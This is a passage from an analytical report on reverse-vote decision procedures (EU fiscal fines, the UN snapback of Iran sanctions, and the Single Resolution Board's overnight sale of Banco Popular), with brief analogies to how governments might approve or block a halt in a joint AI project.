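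Fines still seem remote, and Italy is again an example. When members of its governing majority called for spending beyond the agreed limits, Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, estimated that fines under the 2024 rules could cost the country at least €1 billion every six months. But it described the sanctions as theoretical and thought a political confrontation with Brussels was more likely.

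The Commission has meanwhile been criticised as too rigid. In March 2026 its independent advisory body, the European Fiscal Board, objected to its "rather mechanical approach" to national budget plans for that year, according to Agence Europe's *European Fisal Board warns against “mechanical” application of Stability and Growth Pact* (2026). The Commission had sorted countries into fixed categories and, in the board's view, paid too little attention to the wider economy. Strict assessment can coexist with an unwillingness to punish, as it did in 2016, when officials regarded the findings against Spain and Portugal as technical and the decision about fines as political.

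Experts disagree about whether the EU should keep fines. In 2020 the European Fiscal Board recommended replacing them with rewards for compliance because they were so hard to enforce. Dermine and Larch (2023), in *Solving the enforcement dilemma of the EU fiscal rules*, reject the idea that sanctions on governments are nearly impossible, calling it politically appealing but risky. The statistics fines lend their view some support, but only for small fines in cases where the facts are clear.

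### Why the Commission did not use its new power

In 2012 Seng and Biesenbender predicted that the reverse vote would greatly strengthen the Commission's ability to punish governments. They ranked the euro area's 17 members by how strictly each would probably want to enforce the rules, using an index that combined debt, deficits, borrowing costs, the projected cost of an ageing population, past breaches and the Commission's assessment of each country's budget plans. They then identified the government whose vote would decide whether Greece was fined. It was Spain under a positive vote, but under a reverse vote it was Austria, which was much closer to the strict end of the scale.

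Their analysis of the Council may well be right, but they assumed that the Commission always favoured strict enforcement. In 2016 it recommended the most lenient outcome possible, so it gained nothing from having to satisfy only the stricter governments. Their model shows what a proposer could get through the Council but not what the proposer will want.

The assumption was understandable in 2012, because until then the Council had usually been the more lenient institution. In *Explaining Instability in the Stability and Growth Pact*, Baerg and Hallerberg used human coders and computer analysis to compare the Commission's draft assessments of national budget plans with the texts the Council adopted. The Council was more likely to soften a country's assessment if the country had many votes or a Eurosceptic population, or if the Council was also softening the assessments of others. These texts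 came long before any fine, but the Council could hardly move towards sanctions if it had already removed the criticism. Most of this evidence predates the reverse vote, so it explains why reformers wanted to limit the Council's role but does not show how the Commission would behave afterwards.

The *Conclusion* of Reinout van der Veer's 2020 doctoral dissertation describes a statistical model of deficit procedures from 2005 to 2018. The model estimates how Euroscepticism affected the Commission's decisions when budget conditions were the same. Where the public was more Eurosceptic, the Commission was more likely to open a procedure, apparently to show that it would not give in. The effect was stronger when voters in creditor countries, which wanted strict enforcement, were also turning against the EU. But where Eurosceptic parties had many seats in the national parliament, the Commission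 was much more hesitant.

He then examined four decisions in detail. The Commission pushed for procedures against the United Kingdom in 2008 and Finland around 2010, although the economic grounds were unclear. It backed down over Finland in 2015 and Italy in 2018 despite stronger grounds. By then Eurosceptic parties had entered government in both countries, and the public was paying more attention.

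Van der Veer also attributes part of the change to the 2011 reforms. Before them, Commission officials felt that they shared responsibility with the Council, which made it easier to propose unpopular measures. The reforms gave the Commission more independence and made its officials feel more responsible for the outcome. If he is right, the reverse vote made the Commission less willing to propose such measures because its recommendations became harder to overturn. Experts who advise a joint AI project might likewise recommend a halt more freely if governments had to approve it than if their recommendation would almost certainly stop a very expensive training run.

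This finding needs some caution. Van der Veer's statistics cover the opening of procedures, several steps before a fine, and the link to the 2011 reforms comes from the four case studies. Other things changed between 2010 and 2015 besides the voting rule, including the strength of Eurosceptic parties and the president of the Commission. Van der Veer also stresses that the size of the deficit remains the main reason for opening a procedure and that politics matters mostly in unclear and highly public cases, though a recommendation for a large fine on a euro-area government would always be highly public.

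Sacher's related explanation puts more weight on what officials believed was right. In his account, the Commission applied the rules strictly when the figures were clear, but its leading officials thought it inappropriate to punish governments that cooperated, and they used whatever flexibility the rules offered to avoid doing so. His interviews support this, but officials have reason to describe their own caution as principle, and every case he studied ended without a fine. He accepts that other explanations could fit the same events.

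His account and van der Veer's differ on what would change the Commission's behaviour. If the main obstacle is fear of a political backlash, the Commission should find it easier to fine a country without strong Eurosceptic parties. Portugal was close to that description in 2016, and the Commission still recommended no fine. If the Commission mainly wants cooperation, it should be toughest on governments that openly defy it. Italy's government did so in 2018 and was not fined either, although it changed course before the Commission had to decide. Both motives probably played a part, and a voting rule is unlikely to remove either.

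### Whether the threat works without a fine

A penalty that nobody pays can still be effective if governments obey to avoid it. The Commission's 2014 review of the reforms reported that the average deficit in the EU had fallen from 4.5% of GDP in 2011 to a forecast of about 3%, and the number of countries in the procedure from 23 to 11. But deficits normally shrink as economies recover from a crisis, and the Commission said it could not fully judge the new enforcement powers because it had not used them.

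*International oversight of fiscal discipline* (Franchino, 2024) provides a better test. Franchino analysed the budgets of 25 EU countries between 1994 and 2019, controlling for economic conditions, elections, the make-up of governments and bailouts. A full year in the deficit procedure while a government was drafting its budget lowered the deficit by about 0.56% of GDP. When he compared countries under the procedure with similar ones outside it, the difference in the euro area grew to between 1.7% and 2.8% of GDP after four to five years. The procedure therefore seems to have influenced governments even though no fine followed.

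If the threat of a fine were responsible, the effect should have become stronger in the euro area after 2011, when fines became possible at an earlier stage and harder to block. It should also have been weaker in countries outside the euro, which the regulation cannot fine. Franchino's estimates for separate periods show neither:

| Period | Effect on the deficit in the euro area (% of GDP) | Effect outside the euro area (% of GDP) |
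|---|---|---|
| 1997–2004 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| 2005–2011 | −0.80 | +0.24 |
| 2012–2019 | −0.41 | −1.26 |

Only the euro-area figure for 2005–2011 and the non-euro-area figure for 2012–2019 are statistically distinguishable from zero, and Franchino finds no significant differences between the periods overall. The results don't show that the reverse vote made the procedure less effective, but there is no sign that it helped, and the largest reduction came from governments that faced no reverse-vote fine. Franchino thinks the procedure works through two pressures that don't depend on a fine: embarrassment at home, where the opposition and the press can accuse a government of irresponsibility, and pressure from other finance ministers. Some deterrent effect is still possible, because his method could miss governments that cut their deficits early enough to stay out of the procedure altogether.

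Portugal's promise in July 2016 is the clearest sign that the threat of a fine had some effect. Six days after the Council's finding, facing a possible fine of €359 million, the government offered an additional adjustment for 2017 worth 0.25% of GDP, or about €450 million, which was more than the fine. The Council had already asked for an adjustment of this size, but Portugal had planned to do less until a fine became likely. Despite the threat, Portugal and Spain had both missed the targets that the Council set in 2013, well after the reverse vote came into force. The threat seems to have worked only in the few weeks between the finding and the Commission's recommendation, when the governments could still influence the result.

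The threat of a fine weakens each time the Commission withdraws it. The 2024 reform introduced smaller fines for the older Treaty route, which could help restore the threat if the size of the earlier fines had discouraged their use. The events of 2016 give little support to that idea, because officials who favoured fining Spain and Portugal already considered the amounts symbolic, and Moscovici had objected even to symbolic fines.

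## The return of UN sanctions on Iran under Resolution 2231

Any government in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran could start the procedure for restoring United Nations sanctions, whereas in the EU only the Commission can start a reverse vote on a fine. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the Iran procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned 30 days later, although Russia and China opposed them and could have vetoed an ordinary sanctions resolution.

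The UN Security Council has 15 members. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. Between 2006 and 2010, the Council adopted six resolutions that restricted Iran's nuclear programme and imposed sanctions. In July 2015, Iran accepted limits and inspections under a deal with the five permanent members and Germany, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and agreed to end the earlier measures once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed Iran's first steps.

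### How a veto brings sanctions back

If Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed any new resolution to punish it. The negotiators avoided this with a procedure known as "snapback", in which the Council votes on keeping sanctions lifted instead of on imposing them. The clause is in paragraphs 11 to 13 of the resolution, which appears in full in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). It works as follows:

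1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. Any Council member can propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on that resolution within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

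A permanent member can therefore bring the sanctions back by voting against the resolution. Russia and China can also veto it, but doing so would not help them, since they want it to pass.

| Decision | Who can secure it | Who can stop it | If the Council does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sanctions | Nine members, with no permanent member against | One permanent member, or any seven members who withhold support | No sanctions |
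| Return of the old sanctions, after a notification | One permanent member, or any seven members who withhold support | Nine members, with no permanent member against | Sanctions return |

Among the permanent members, this works like negative consensus, since one supporter of the sanctions is enough. Abstentions also help the sanctions.

The notifying state needs no finding from the IAEA or any other expert body. The Council said it would consider the views of the states involved and of an advisory board set up under the deal, but neither can stop the procedure. The notifying state cannot choose how severe the sanctions will be, because the only package available is the one the Council had already written. Governments therefore do not have to spend the 30 days drafting sanctions.

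The clause could also be used only once, because no sanctions would then be left to restore. Iran had warned that it would treat their return as grounds to stop honouring the deal. But during the 30 days, the notifying state could halt the process by telling the Council that the issue had been resolved. A notification could therefore serve as a threat, much as the prospect of a fine did with Portugal in 2016.

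Resolution 2231 also favoured Iran with an automatic expiry on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. The Council would then stop considering Iran's nuclear programme, unless the old sanctions had returned by that date. Weller (2020) explains in *The Controversy about the Iranian Nuclear Sanctions Snapback* that the scheduled expiry of the remaining restrictions was meant to reassure Iran that no state, particularly the United States, could block it.

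The resolution also used a reverse vote for civilian trade. A commission of the deal's members reviewed proposals to supply Iran with certain nuclear-related goods, and its recommendations stood unless the Council rejected them within five working days. A permanent member could therefore protect a recommendation to approve or refuse a proposal by vetoing the Council's attempt to reject it.

### The American attempt of 2020

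The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. A UN restriction on arms sales to Iran was due to expire in October 2020, and in August the United States asked the Council to extend it. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States, while Russia and China voted against and the other 11 members abstained.

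The United States then turned to the reverse vote. On 20 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave notice that Iran was in significant non-performance. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, reported in its *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020) that 13 of the 15 members, including France and the United Kingdom, wrote to the Council's president to oppose the notification. They objected that only a participant in the deal could use the clause, and the United States had left.

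Craft (2020), the American ambassador, set out her country's legal case in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*. Paragraph 10 of the resolution lists the "JCPOA participants" by name, including the United States. Paragraph 11 gives the right to notify to any "JCPOA participant State", which excludes the European Union because it is not a state. Craft argued that the Council had therefore considered whom to exclude and had not required a state to still be taking part. She added that the deal was a political arrangement that the United States could leave without breaking international law, and that only a new resolution could remove its name from the list.

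Weller, a professor of international law, disagreed. He argued that in ordinary language a state that has left a deal is not a participant in it, and that the American order of May 2018 referred to "ceasing" participation. He also thought that a state had to try the deal's own dispute procedure before using the snapback clause, and only current members could use that procedure. Letting an outsider use snapback to destroy the deal would, in his view, defeat the clause's purpose of enforcing it. A group of international lawyers reached the same conclusion in a note on Völkerrechtsblog (2020), and even John Bolton, who had been Donald Trump's national security adviser when the United States withdrew, called the American position legally incorrect.

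The text supports the American reading more than the 13 letters suggest, because the list in paragraph 10 is unconditional. But that reading would have let a government that had stopped giving Iran the deal's benefits use Iran's breaches to end those benefits altogether. The drafters could have prevented the dispute with one sentence on what happens to a member's rights when it leaves. A joint AI project would need such a sentence for the right to trigger a halt.

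The Council's president in August was Dian Triansyah Djani of Indonesia, whose delegation had written that the United States "cannot invoke the snapback mechanism". Djani said that he could take no further action because so many members disagreed with the notification, and his successor from Niger took the same view. Neither put a resolution to a vote, which denied the United States a chance to use its veto. A resolution to keep sanctions lifted would have had the support of 13 members, but an American veto would have defeated it, and holding the vote would have implied that the notification was valid.

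Under the American interpretation, this made no difference because the sanctions would return whether or not anyone proposed a resolution. The United States announced on 19 September that they had returned. UN Secretary-General António Guterres declined to act on the announcement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Allies Spar Over Iran Sanctions*, he told the Council that there was "uncertainty" and that it was not his place to proceed as if there were none. The arms restriction expired on 18 October as planned.

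The United States threatened to use its own laws against anyone who ignored the sanctions it considered restored. *United States Fails to Secure Multilateral Snapback Sanctions Against Iran* (2021), a note in the American Journal of International Law, points out that EU law prohibited European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Iran, so a company could break American rules by doing business there and European rules by stopping. Weller observed that the United States could easily have ended the deal by remaining a member and using the snapback clause.

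### Thirty days in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, often called the E3, had not left the deal. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the resolution was due to expire. If they had waited until after the middle of September, the clause would have expired before the 30 days were up.

By then the deal had largely collapsed. France told the Council that Iran had exceeded all of the deal's limits and restricted inspections. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The last known stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons.

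The E3 offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the inspectors, accounted for the uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran responded in part on 9 September by signing an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on resuming inspections. Russia and China presented the agreement as proof that diplomacy was working, but the E3 said Iran had still not taken the concrete steps they had asked for.

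No member had proposed a resolution to keep sanctions lifted, so South Korea, as Council president, introduced one on 8 September. Security Council Report (2025) noted that South Korea did not schedule a vote at once because talks were continuing. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records the 19 September vote as four in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against, and two abstentions (Guyana and South Korea).

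The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. But if the same nine governments had proposed new sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, and Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal. The reverse rule therefore changed the outcome, which it had not clearly done in the EU's case against Spain and Portugal.

On 26 September, Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that the proposal failed by the same margin. Sierra Leone and Slovenia said that an extension should come with specific conditions for Iran, and Guyana, which abstained, doubted that more time alone would be enough. Because the extension was an ordinary resolution, France, the United Kingdom and the United States could have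 vetoed it even if it had won nine votes.

The sanctions returned at midnight GMT, on the evening of 27 September in New York, so some governments give the date as 28 September. The sanctions include an arms embargo, a freeze on certain Iranian assets abroad, restrictions on missile development and a demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. They do not apply retroactively to contracts that were lawful when signed.

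### Whether the return was valid

Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. At the meeting on 26 September, Russia's ambassador said "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", and Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void".

One of their arguments was that the E3 had broken the deal themselves and so could not complain about Iran. Russia called them "chronic violators" of the deal and the resolution. China and Iran also blamed the American withdrawal, which had deprived Iran of much of the economic benefit it was promised. This may explain why Iran stopped complying, but the clause does not require the notifying state to have kept all its own commitments, and the three countries were still members of the deal, unlike the United States in 2020.

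A stronger objection, made in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, is that a complaint had to start with the deal's own dispute procedure and could not go straight to the Council. The E3 had invoked that procedure in January 2020, but it is debatable whether a complaint more than five years old still counted. The United Kingdom replied that paragraph 11 requires only a notification from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance.

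The two sides had partly exchanged arguments since 2020. Weller had used the dispute procedure to show that the United States lacked standing, and in 2025 opponents of the sanctions used the same procedure against the Europeans. The British reply relied on the wording of paragraph 11 alone, much as Craft had. The E3 could rely on that wording more easily because the word "participant" clearly covered them. Their claim also had far more support in the Council, where nine members voted against continued relief.

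Russia and China also argue that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's authority over the subject. In March 2026, Russia added that the older resolutions had "lost their force in 2015" and that the Council had taken no other decision since. But under paragraph 9, the scheduled expiry does not happen if the old measures have already returned through snapback. The expiry argument therefore depends on whether the August notification was valid. If it was, the expiry was cancelled, and sanctions returned because the Council made no further decision.

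The E3 have the better case on the text, though the dispute procedure remains a real weakness in their argument. The reverse vote could not settle this disagreement because it fixed what would happen if the Council did nothing after a valid notification, but not who would decide whether a notification was valid. In 2020 the Council's presidents in effect decided against the United States by refusing to act. In 2025 the president put the resolution to a vote, and Russia and China were left to contest the result afterwards.

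### The committee and the expert panel

The Council had carried out the sanctions through a committee of its members, known as the 1737 Committee after the 2006 resolution that created it, and a panel of experts who investigated violations. Supporters of snapback say both bodies returned with the sanctions. However, the committee needed a chair and the panel needed members, and Russia and China could block these appointments.

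| Step after the sanctions returned | What it needed | Result by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a committee chair | Agreement in the Council | No chair |
| Appoint experts | Agreement in the committee | No experts |
| Update the sanctions list | Agreement in the committee | Blocked |
| Report to the Council | Consensus in the committee | Blocked |
| Discuss the committee in the Council | Nine votes, no veto | Discussed |
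| Renew the expert panel | Nine votes and no veto | Vetoed |

The Council could discuss the committee because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. The United States held the presidency in March 2026 and scheduled a briefing on the committee for that month. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that Russia and China responded by blocking the whole month's schedule, and also objected to a draft report that the United States had written while acting as chair. Russia then demanded a vote on the agenda of the 12 March meeting. It lost 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, and the briefing took place.

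In April, Russia and China opposed an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies, and rejected the experts the UN secretariat had proposed. Because the members could not agree on a chair for the 1737 Committee, they did not appoint chairs for any of the Council's other committees and working groups. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told the newspaper that Russia was retaliating for the return of sanctions, with implicit support from China.

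Russia and China responded to losing a veto by blocking appointments, as the United States did in the WTO. This has had less legal effect than in the WTO because, on the E3's reading, the sanctions bind every UN member even if the committee has no chair.

The panel of experts had a one-year mandate, due to end on 26 September 2026. On 17 September, 11 Security Council members voted to renew it, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. Little independent monitoring had taken place by then, although news reports described the veto as ending it. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) notes that Guterres had proposed members for the panel, but they were never approved.

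The committee survived because it has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explains. Abolishing it would take a new resolution, which France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto. The panel ended because it needed a new resolution to continue, which Russia or China could veto. The 2015 negotiators had applied reverse voting to the sanctions but not to the panel's mandate. If that mandate had lasted until the Council voted to end it, Russia and China could not have closed the panel, although they could still have kept it without members.

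### Enforcement without a monitor

Enforcement depends on individual governments, which apply the sanctions if they consider them to be in force. Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026) reports that in June 2026 eight governments, including Iran's Gulf neighbours Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, called on all UN members to implement the measures in full. As Russia and China interpret the law, they have no legal reason to do so.

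The United States accuses Russia of directly breaking the restored rules. In an editorial presenting the American government's views, VOA says that Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 and has repeatedly acquired short-range ballistic missiles from it. These accusations come from a government that was soon at war with Iran, and an expert panel would normally have investigated them. Jennifer Locetta, the deputy American ambassador, said that without the panel the Council had lost its main source of impartial evidence on violations.

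It is also hard to tell what the UN sanctions have added to other pressure on Iran. The United States had its own extensive sanctions before September 2025 and has continued to expand them. On the day of the veto, it announced measures against two companies and three people it accused of helping Iran evade American sanctions. American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which began in February 2026, make it even harder to attribute changes in Iran's trade or behaviour to the UN sanctions.

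The sanctions have not yet made Iran comply with the old resolutions, which require it to suspend enrichment and let the IAEA verify the suspension. In *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force Despite Panel* (2026), the British ambassador said that inspectors still could not verify the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, and that Iran had denied them access to key facilities.

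Governments that support the sanctions are looking for a substitute for the panel. After a Russian veto ended the panel on North Korea in 2024, a group of countries set up a monitoring team outside the Council's control. France said it would study how to ensure enforcement, and by 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body for Iran, according to Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*. Russia and China could not veto a body outside the Council, but they would not have to cooperate with it.

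## Resolving a failing bank within 24 hours in the euro area

The Security Council had 30 days to stop the sanctions on Iran from returning. A failing bank can run out of cash much faster, so when an EU agency decides to take over a large euro-area bank, political institutions have only 24 hours to object. The agency has used this procedure a few times, most famously in June 2017, when it sold a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, overnight for one euro.

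### Why a bank cannot wait

A bank lends money for years but lets most depositors withdraw theirs at any time, and it keeps only enough cash for ordinary withdrawals. Once depositors suspect it is failing, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do. Authorities therefore try to announce the failure and the remedy together, before branches and markets open. If they announced the failure and then debated for a week, the bank would probably run out of cash before they finished. The preamble to the EU's rules says that even news that officials are examining a bank could harm it.

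Ordinary insolvency works badly for a large bank because it can interrupt payments and spread the trouble to other banks. In the financial crisis, governments instead spent billions of euros on lenders such as Dexia (Euronews, 2023). In 2012, the Commission proposed another option, called resolution. A public authority takes control of the failing bank, and shareholders bear the first losses. The authority can sell the bank, move its business to a temporary "bridge" bank, separate out its bad assets, or cancel some of its debts and turn others into shares.

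### The deadlines in Article 18

The procedure for large euro-area banks is in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014*, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in July 2014. The Single Resolution Board is the agency in charge.

1. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks, consults the Board and finds that a bank is failing or likely to fail. The Board can make this finding itself only if it has told the ECB that it intends to and the ECB does not make one within three days.
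2. The Board checks two further conditions. No private or supervisory measure may have a reasonable prospect of preventing the failure in time, and resolution must be in the public interest. This means that it is necessary and proportionate for aims such as financial stability, and that ordinary insolvency would not achieve them as well.
3. The Board adopts a resolution scheme, which says what will happen to the bank and how much money, if any, will come from a common fund.
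4. The Board sends the scheme to the Commission immediately, and the 24 hours begin.

The grounds for objecting depend on the institution:

| Who can object | Ground | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Any discretionary part of the scheme, except the two matters below | 24 hours | Board changes the scheme within 8 hours |
| Council, if the Commission proposes it within 12 hours | Resolution is not in the public interest | 24 hours | The bank is wound up under national law |
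| Council, if the Commission proposes it within 12 hours | The amount from the fund needs a material change | 24 hours | If the Council approves the change, the Board changes the scheme within 8 hours |

All the deadlines for objecting run from when the Board sends the scheme. If the Commission takes its full 12 hours to make a proposal, governments have 12 left. They vote in writing because there is no time to meet, according to the Council of the European Union's *Decision 2016 228* (2016). The Council decides by simple majority, or 14 of the EU's 27 governments. Any institution that objects must give reasons.

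For governments, this is a reverse vote, because a scheme can take effect without any of them voting. Rejecting a scheme takes a smaller share of governments than rejecting a fiscal fine. But they can vote only if the Commission makes a proposal, and without one, even all 27 governments together cannot object.

If the Council objects on the ground that resolution is not in the public interest, the bank still goes into national insolvency proceedings, so governments are choosing between two ways of dealing with a failed bank. This makes a very short window for objections easier to accept. Governments would have more reason to object to a halt in an AI training run, because a successful objection would let the run continue as they wanted.

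Article 18 gives the Commission and the Council only hours to act, but it sets no deadline for the ECB to find that a bank is failing, or for the Board to adopt a scheme after that. The WTO's rules, by contrast, set deadlines for panels, although panels often miss them.

### Banco Popular on 6 and 7 June 2017

Banco Popular announced in February 2017 that it needed €5.7 billion of extraordinary provisions and had lost almost €3.5 billion the year before. Rating agencies downgraded it several times that spring, and depositors withdrew their money. On 12 May its liquid assets fell below the legal minimum. On the morning of 5 June it asked the Bank of Spain for emergency loans, and that afternoon it asked for more. The ECB did not object to emergency lending for the period until 8 June, but the Bank of Spain provided only part of the money and then said it could not lend any more.

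The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024) gives most of what happened next:

- **6 June:** The ECB found that Popular was failing or likely to fail because it would soon be unable to pay its debts. Popular's directors told the ECB that they had reached the same conclusion. The accounting firm Deloitte gave the Board its estimate of what the bank was worth. One of the two remaining potential buyers, Banco Bilbao Vizcaya Argentaria (BBVA), dropped out.
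- **Midnight:** The deadline for bids passed without an offer.
- **3.12 a.m., 7 June:** Banco Santander, the other potential buyer, offered €1.
- **5.13 a.m.:** The Board sent its scheme to the Commission.
- **Later on 7 June:** The Commission endorsed the scheme, and Spain's bank restructuring fund, the FROB, carried it out.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017) gives the arrival time but not the hour of the endorsement. The Board had prepared its scheme within about two hours of the bid. Because the Commission agreed that resolution was in the public interest, it made no proposal to the Council, and governments did not vote.

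The scheme cancelled all of Popular's existing shares, which had a face value of about €2.1 billion. Popular had also issued two kinds of bonds that count towards a bank's capital and absorb losses when it fails. The Board turned the riskier kind, Additional Tier 1, into shares and cancelled those shares too. It turned the other kind, Tier 2, into new shares and transferred them to Santander for €1. Depositors lost nothing. The Single Resolution Board (2017) announced that Popular would operate normally as part of Santander with immediate effect.

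### How the Board prepared the sale

The Board had been preparing for at least two weeks. It hired Deloitte on 23 May and asked Popular for the necessary data the next day. Deloitte's main valuation was provisional, which the regulation allows in urgent cases if the valuer includes a margin for further losses.

Popular had already begun looking for a buyer privately in April and had set up an online data room where interested banks could study its accounts. On Saturday 3 June, the Board told the FROB to contact the five banks that had shown interest. Two declined and the ECB excluded a third. Santander and BBVA signed confidentiality agreements on Sunday and had access to the data on Monday.

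Santander had told Popular on 16 May that it could not make a concrete bid. By June the terms were different, because the authorities could wipe out the shareholders and some bondholders before a sale. This probably explains why the bank found a buyer overnight after failing to find one in two months.

The Board's formal plan for Popular, adopted in December 2016, was less useful. Its preferred method was a "bail-in", which makes creditors absorb losses while the bank stays in business, but the Board decided the following June that this did not suit the circumstances. The plan may still have helped officials understand the bank, but it had not provided the data room and list of buyers that the sale depended on. The sale also depended on luck, since only one bidder remained and its offer was three hours late.

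The Commission could respond quickly because it had been following the preparations before 5.13. It has a permanent observer at the Board's meetings, who can join the debate and see every document, and the Board must keep it informed of preparations for a resolution. A short objection window is much more reasonable when those who might object have followed the work. An AI halt would similarly need preparation before the recommendation.

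### What the courts said about the sale

Investors challenged the resolution soon afterwards. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed five of their actions on 1 June 2022, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme* (2022). One of the investors, the shareholder Aeris Invest, appealed to the Court of Justice and lost in October 2024.

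Aeris complained that the Board had accepted Santander's late offer without telling BBVA that it could also bid late. The Court replied that the Board may set aside the rules for a sale, including the time limit for bids, if following them would endanger financial stability. It added that getting the highest price is not an objective of resolution, although the Board should try to get a good price where it can.

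Aeris also argued that Popular was solvent and had only run short of cash, that emergency loans or a temporary freeze on payments would have been milder, and that wiping out the shareholders was disproportionate. The Court answered that the law permits resolution only when nothing else is likely to save the bank in time, and that a failure caused by a shortage of cash is just as dangerous to the financial system as one caused by insolvency. In its view, the shareholders lost their money because the bank was failing, not because of the decision to cancel their shares.

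These rulings establish that the sale was lawful, but they are weaker evidence that it was a good decision. Judges reviewing a resolution look for factual mistakes, manifest errors of assessment and misuse of power, and do not replace the authorities' judgment with their own. Deloitte's best estimate was that Popular was worth minus €2 billion, but its range ran from minus €8.2 billion to plus €1.3 billion, which was too wide for anyone to be confident that €1 was the right price.

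Deloitte later concluded that shareholders and creditors would not have done better if Popular had gone into ordinary insolvency. The firm was in effect assessing the consequences of a sale that had relied on its own valuation, and investors accused it of bias. Euronews reported in November 2023 that judges had rejected the accusation and found no manifest errors in Deloitte's work.

The haste and secrecy also made it harder to challenge the decision at the time. The Board published a redacted version of the scheme in July 2017, and Aeris had to bring its case that September, before the Board published fuller versions in February and October 2018. The Court accepted that the Board could keep the remaining details confidential.

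Santander remained exposed to some older claims against Popular. In September 2025, more than eight years after the overnight sale, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Banco Popular* (2025) that investors who had sued Popular before the resolution, to have a transaction declared void or to obtain damages, could enforce the resulting rights against Santander.

### Whose decision is binding

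Under Article 18, a scheme can take effect only if neither the Council nor the Commission objects within 24 hours. This looks like a pure reverse vote, in which silence from both is enough. The General Court came close to that reading in the 2022 case brought by two foundations, when it held that the Board's scheme could be binding whether or not the Commission endorsed it.

The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 18 June 2024, in *Commission v SRB* (C-551/22 P). According to the Court's summary, the Board adopts the scheme, but only the Commission's endorsement gives it legal force. Investors must therefore sue the Commission, though they can still argue that the Board's scheme was unlawful. The foundations had sued only the Board, so seven years after the sale the Court dismissed their action as inadmissible.

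The ruling relies on *Meroni v High Authority*, a case from 1958. The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community (a forerunner of the EU), had delegated some of its powers to other bodies. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if others can check their use against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make policy, because the treaties gave that responsibility to the institution itself. The High Authority had kept the power to refuse approval of the other bodies' decisions, but the Court held that this was not enough to make the delegation lawful.

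A reverse vote on an agency's recommendation comes close to the arrangement that the Court rejected in 1958, since the agency makes the decision and a political institution can only refuse it. The Board has wide discretion over whether and how to resolve a bank. In the Court's view, Article 18 is lawful because the Commission, and sometimes the Council, makes the final assessment of those choices. The Council can remain silent, but the Commission has a duty to endorse the scheme or object to it within 24 hours. The ruling implies that if the Commission did neither, the scheme would not take effect.

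Fiscal fines do not raise the same difficulty, because the Commission is an EU institution, not an agency. Rödl's objection that the reverse vote shifts power from the Council to the Commission is related, but concerns the balance between two institutions that the treaties created.

*Meroni* would not bind a joint AI project with its own founding treaty, because that treaty could give a technical body as much power as governments liked. The distinction is still useful. A body that only checks whether a model has crossed a measurable danger threshold has a narrow task, and governments could more comfortably let its finding stand unless they object. If it must also weigh the danger against the cost of stopping, it is making policy, and governments may want somebody politically responsible to approve the halt. The bank rules show that approval can be quick when it must come from one prepared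 institution and not from the member governments, but that institution can then block the decision by doing nothing.

### The Veneto banks and other cases

On 23 June 2017, sixteen days after the sale of Popular, the Board decided not to resolve two banks in north-eastern Italy, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca. The ECB had found that day that both were failing because they had repeatedly breached capital requirements. The Board agreed that nothing else could save them, but it concluded that resolution was not in the public interest because neither bank provided critical functions and their failure was unlikely to do significant harm to financial stability (Single Resolution Board, 2017). The banks went into Italian insolvency proceedings instead.

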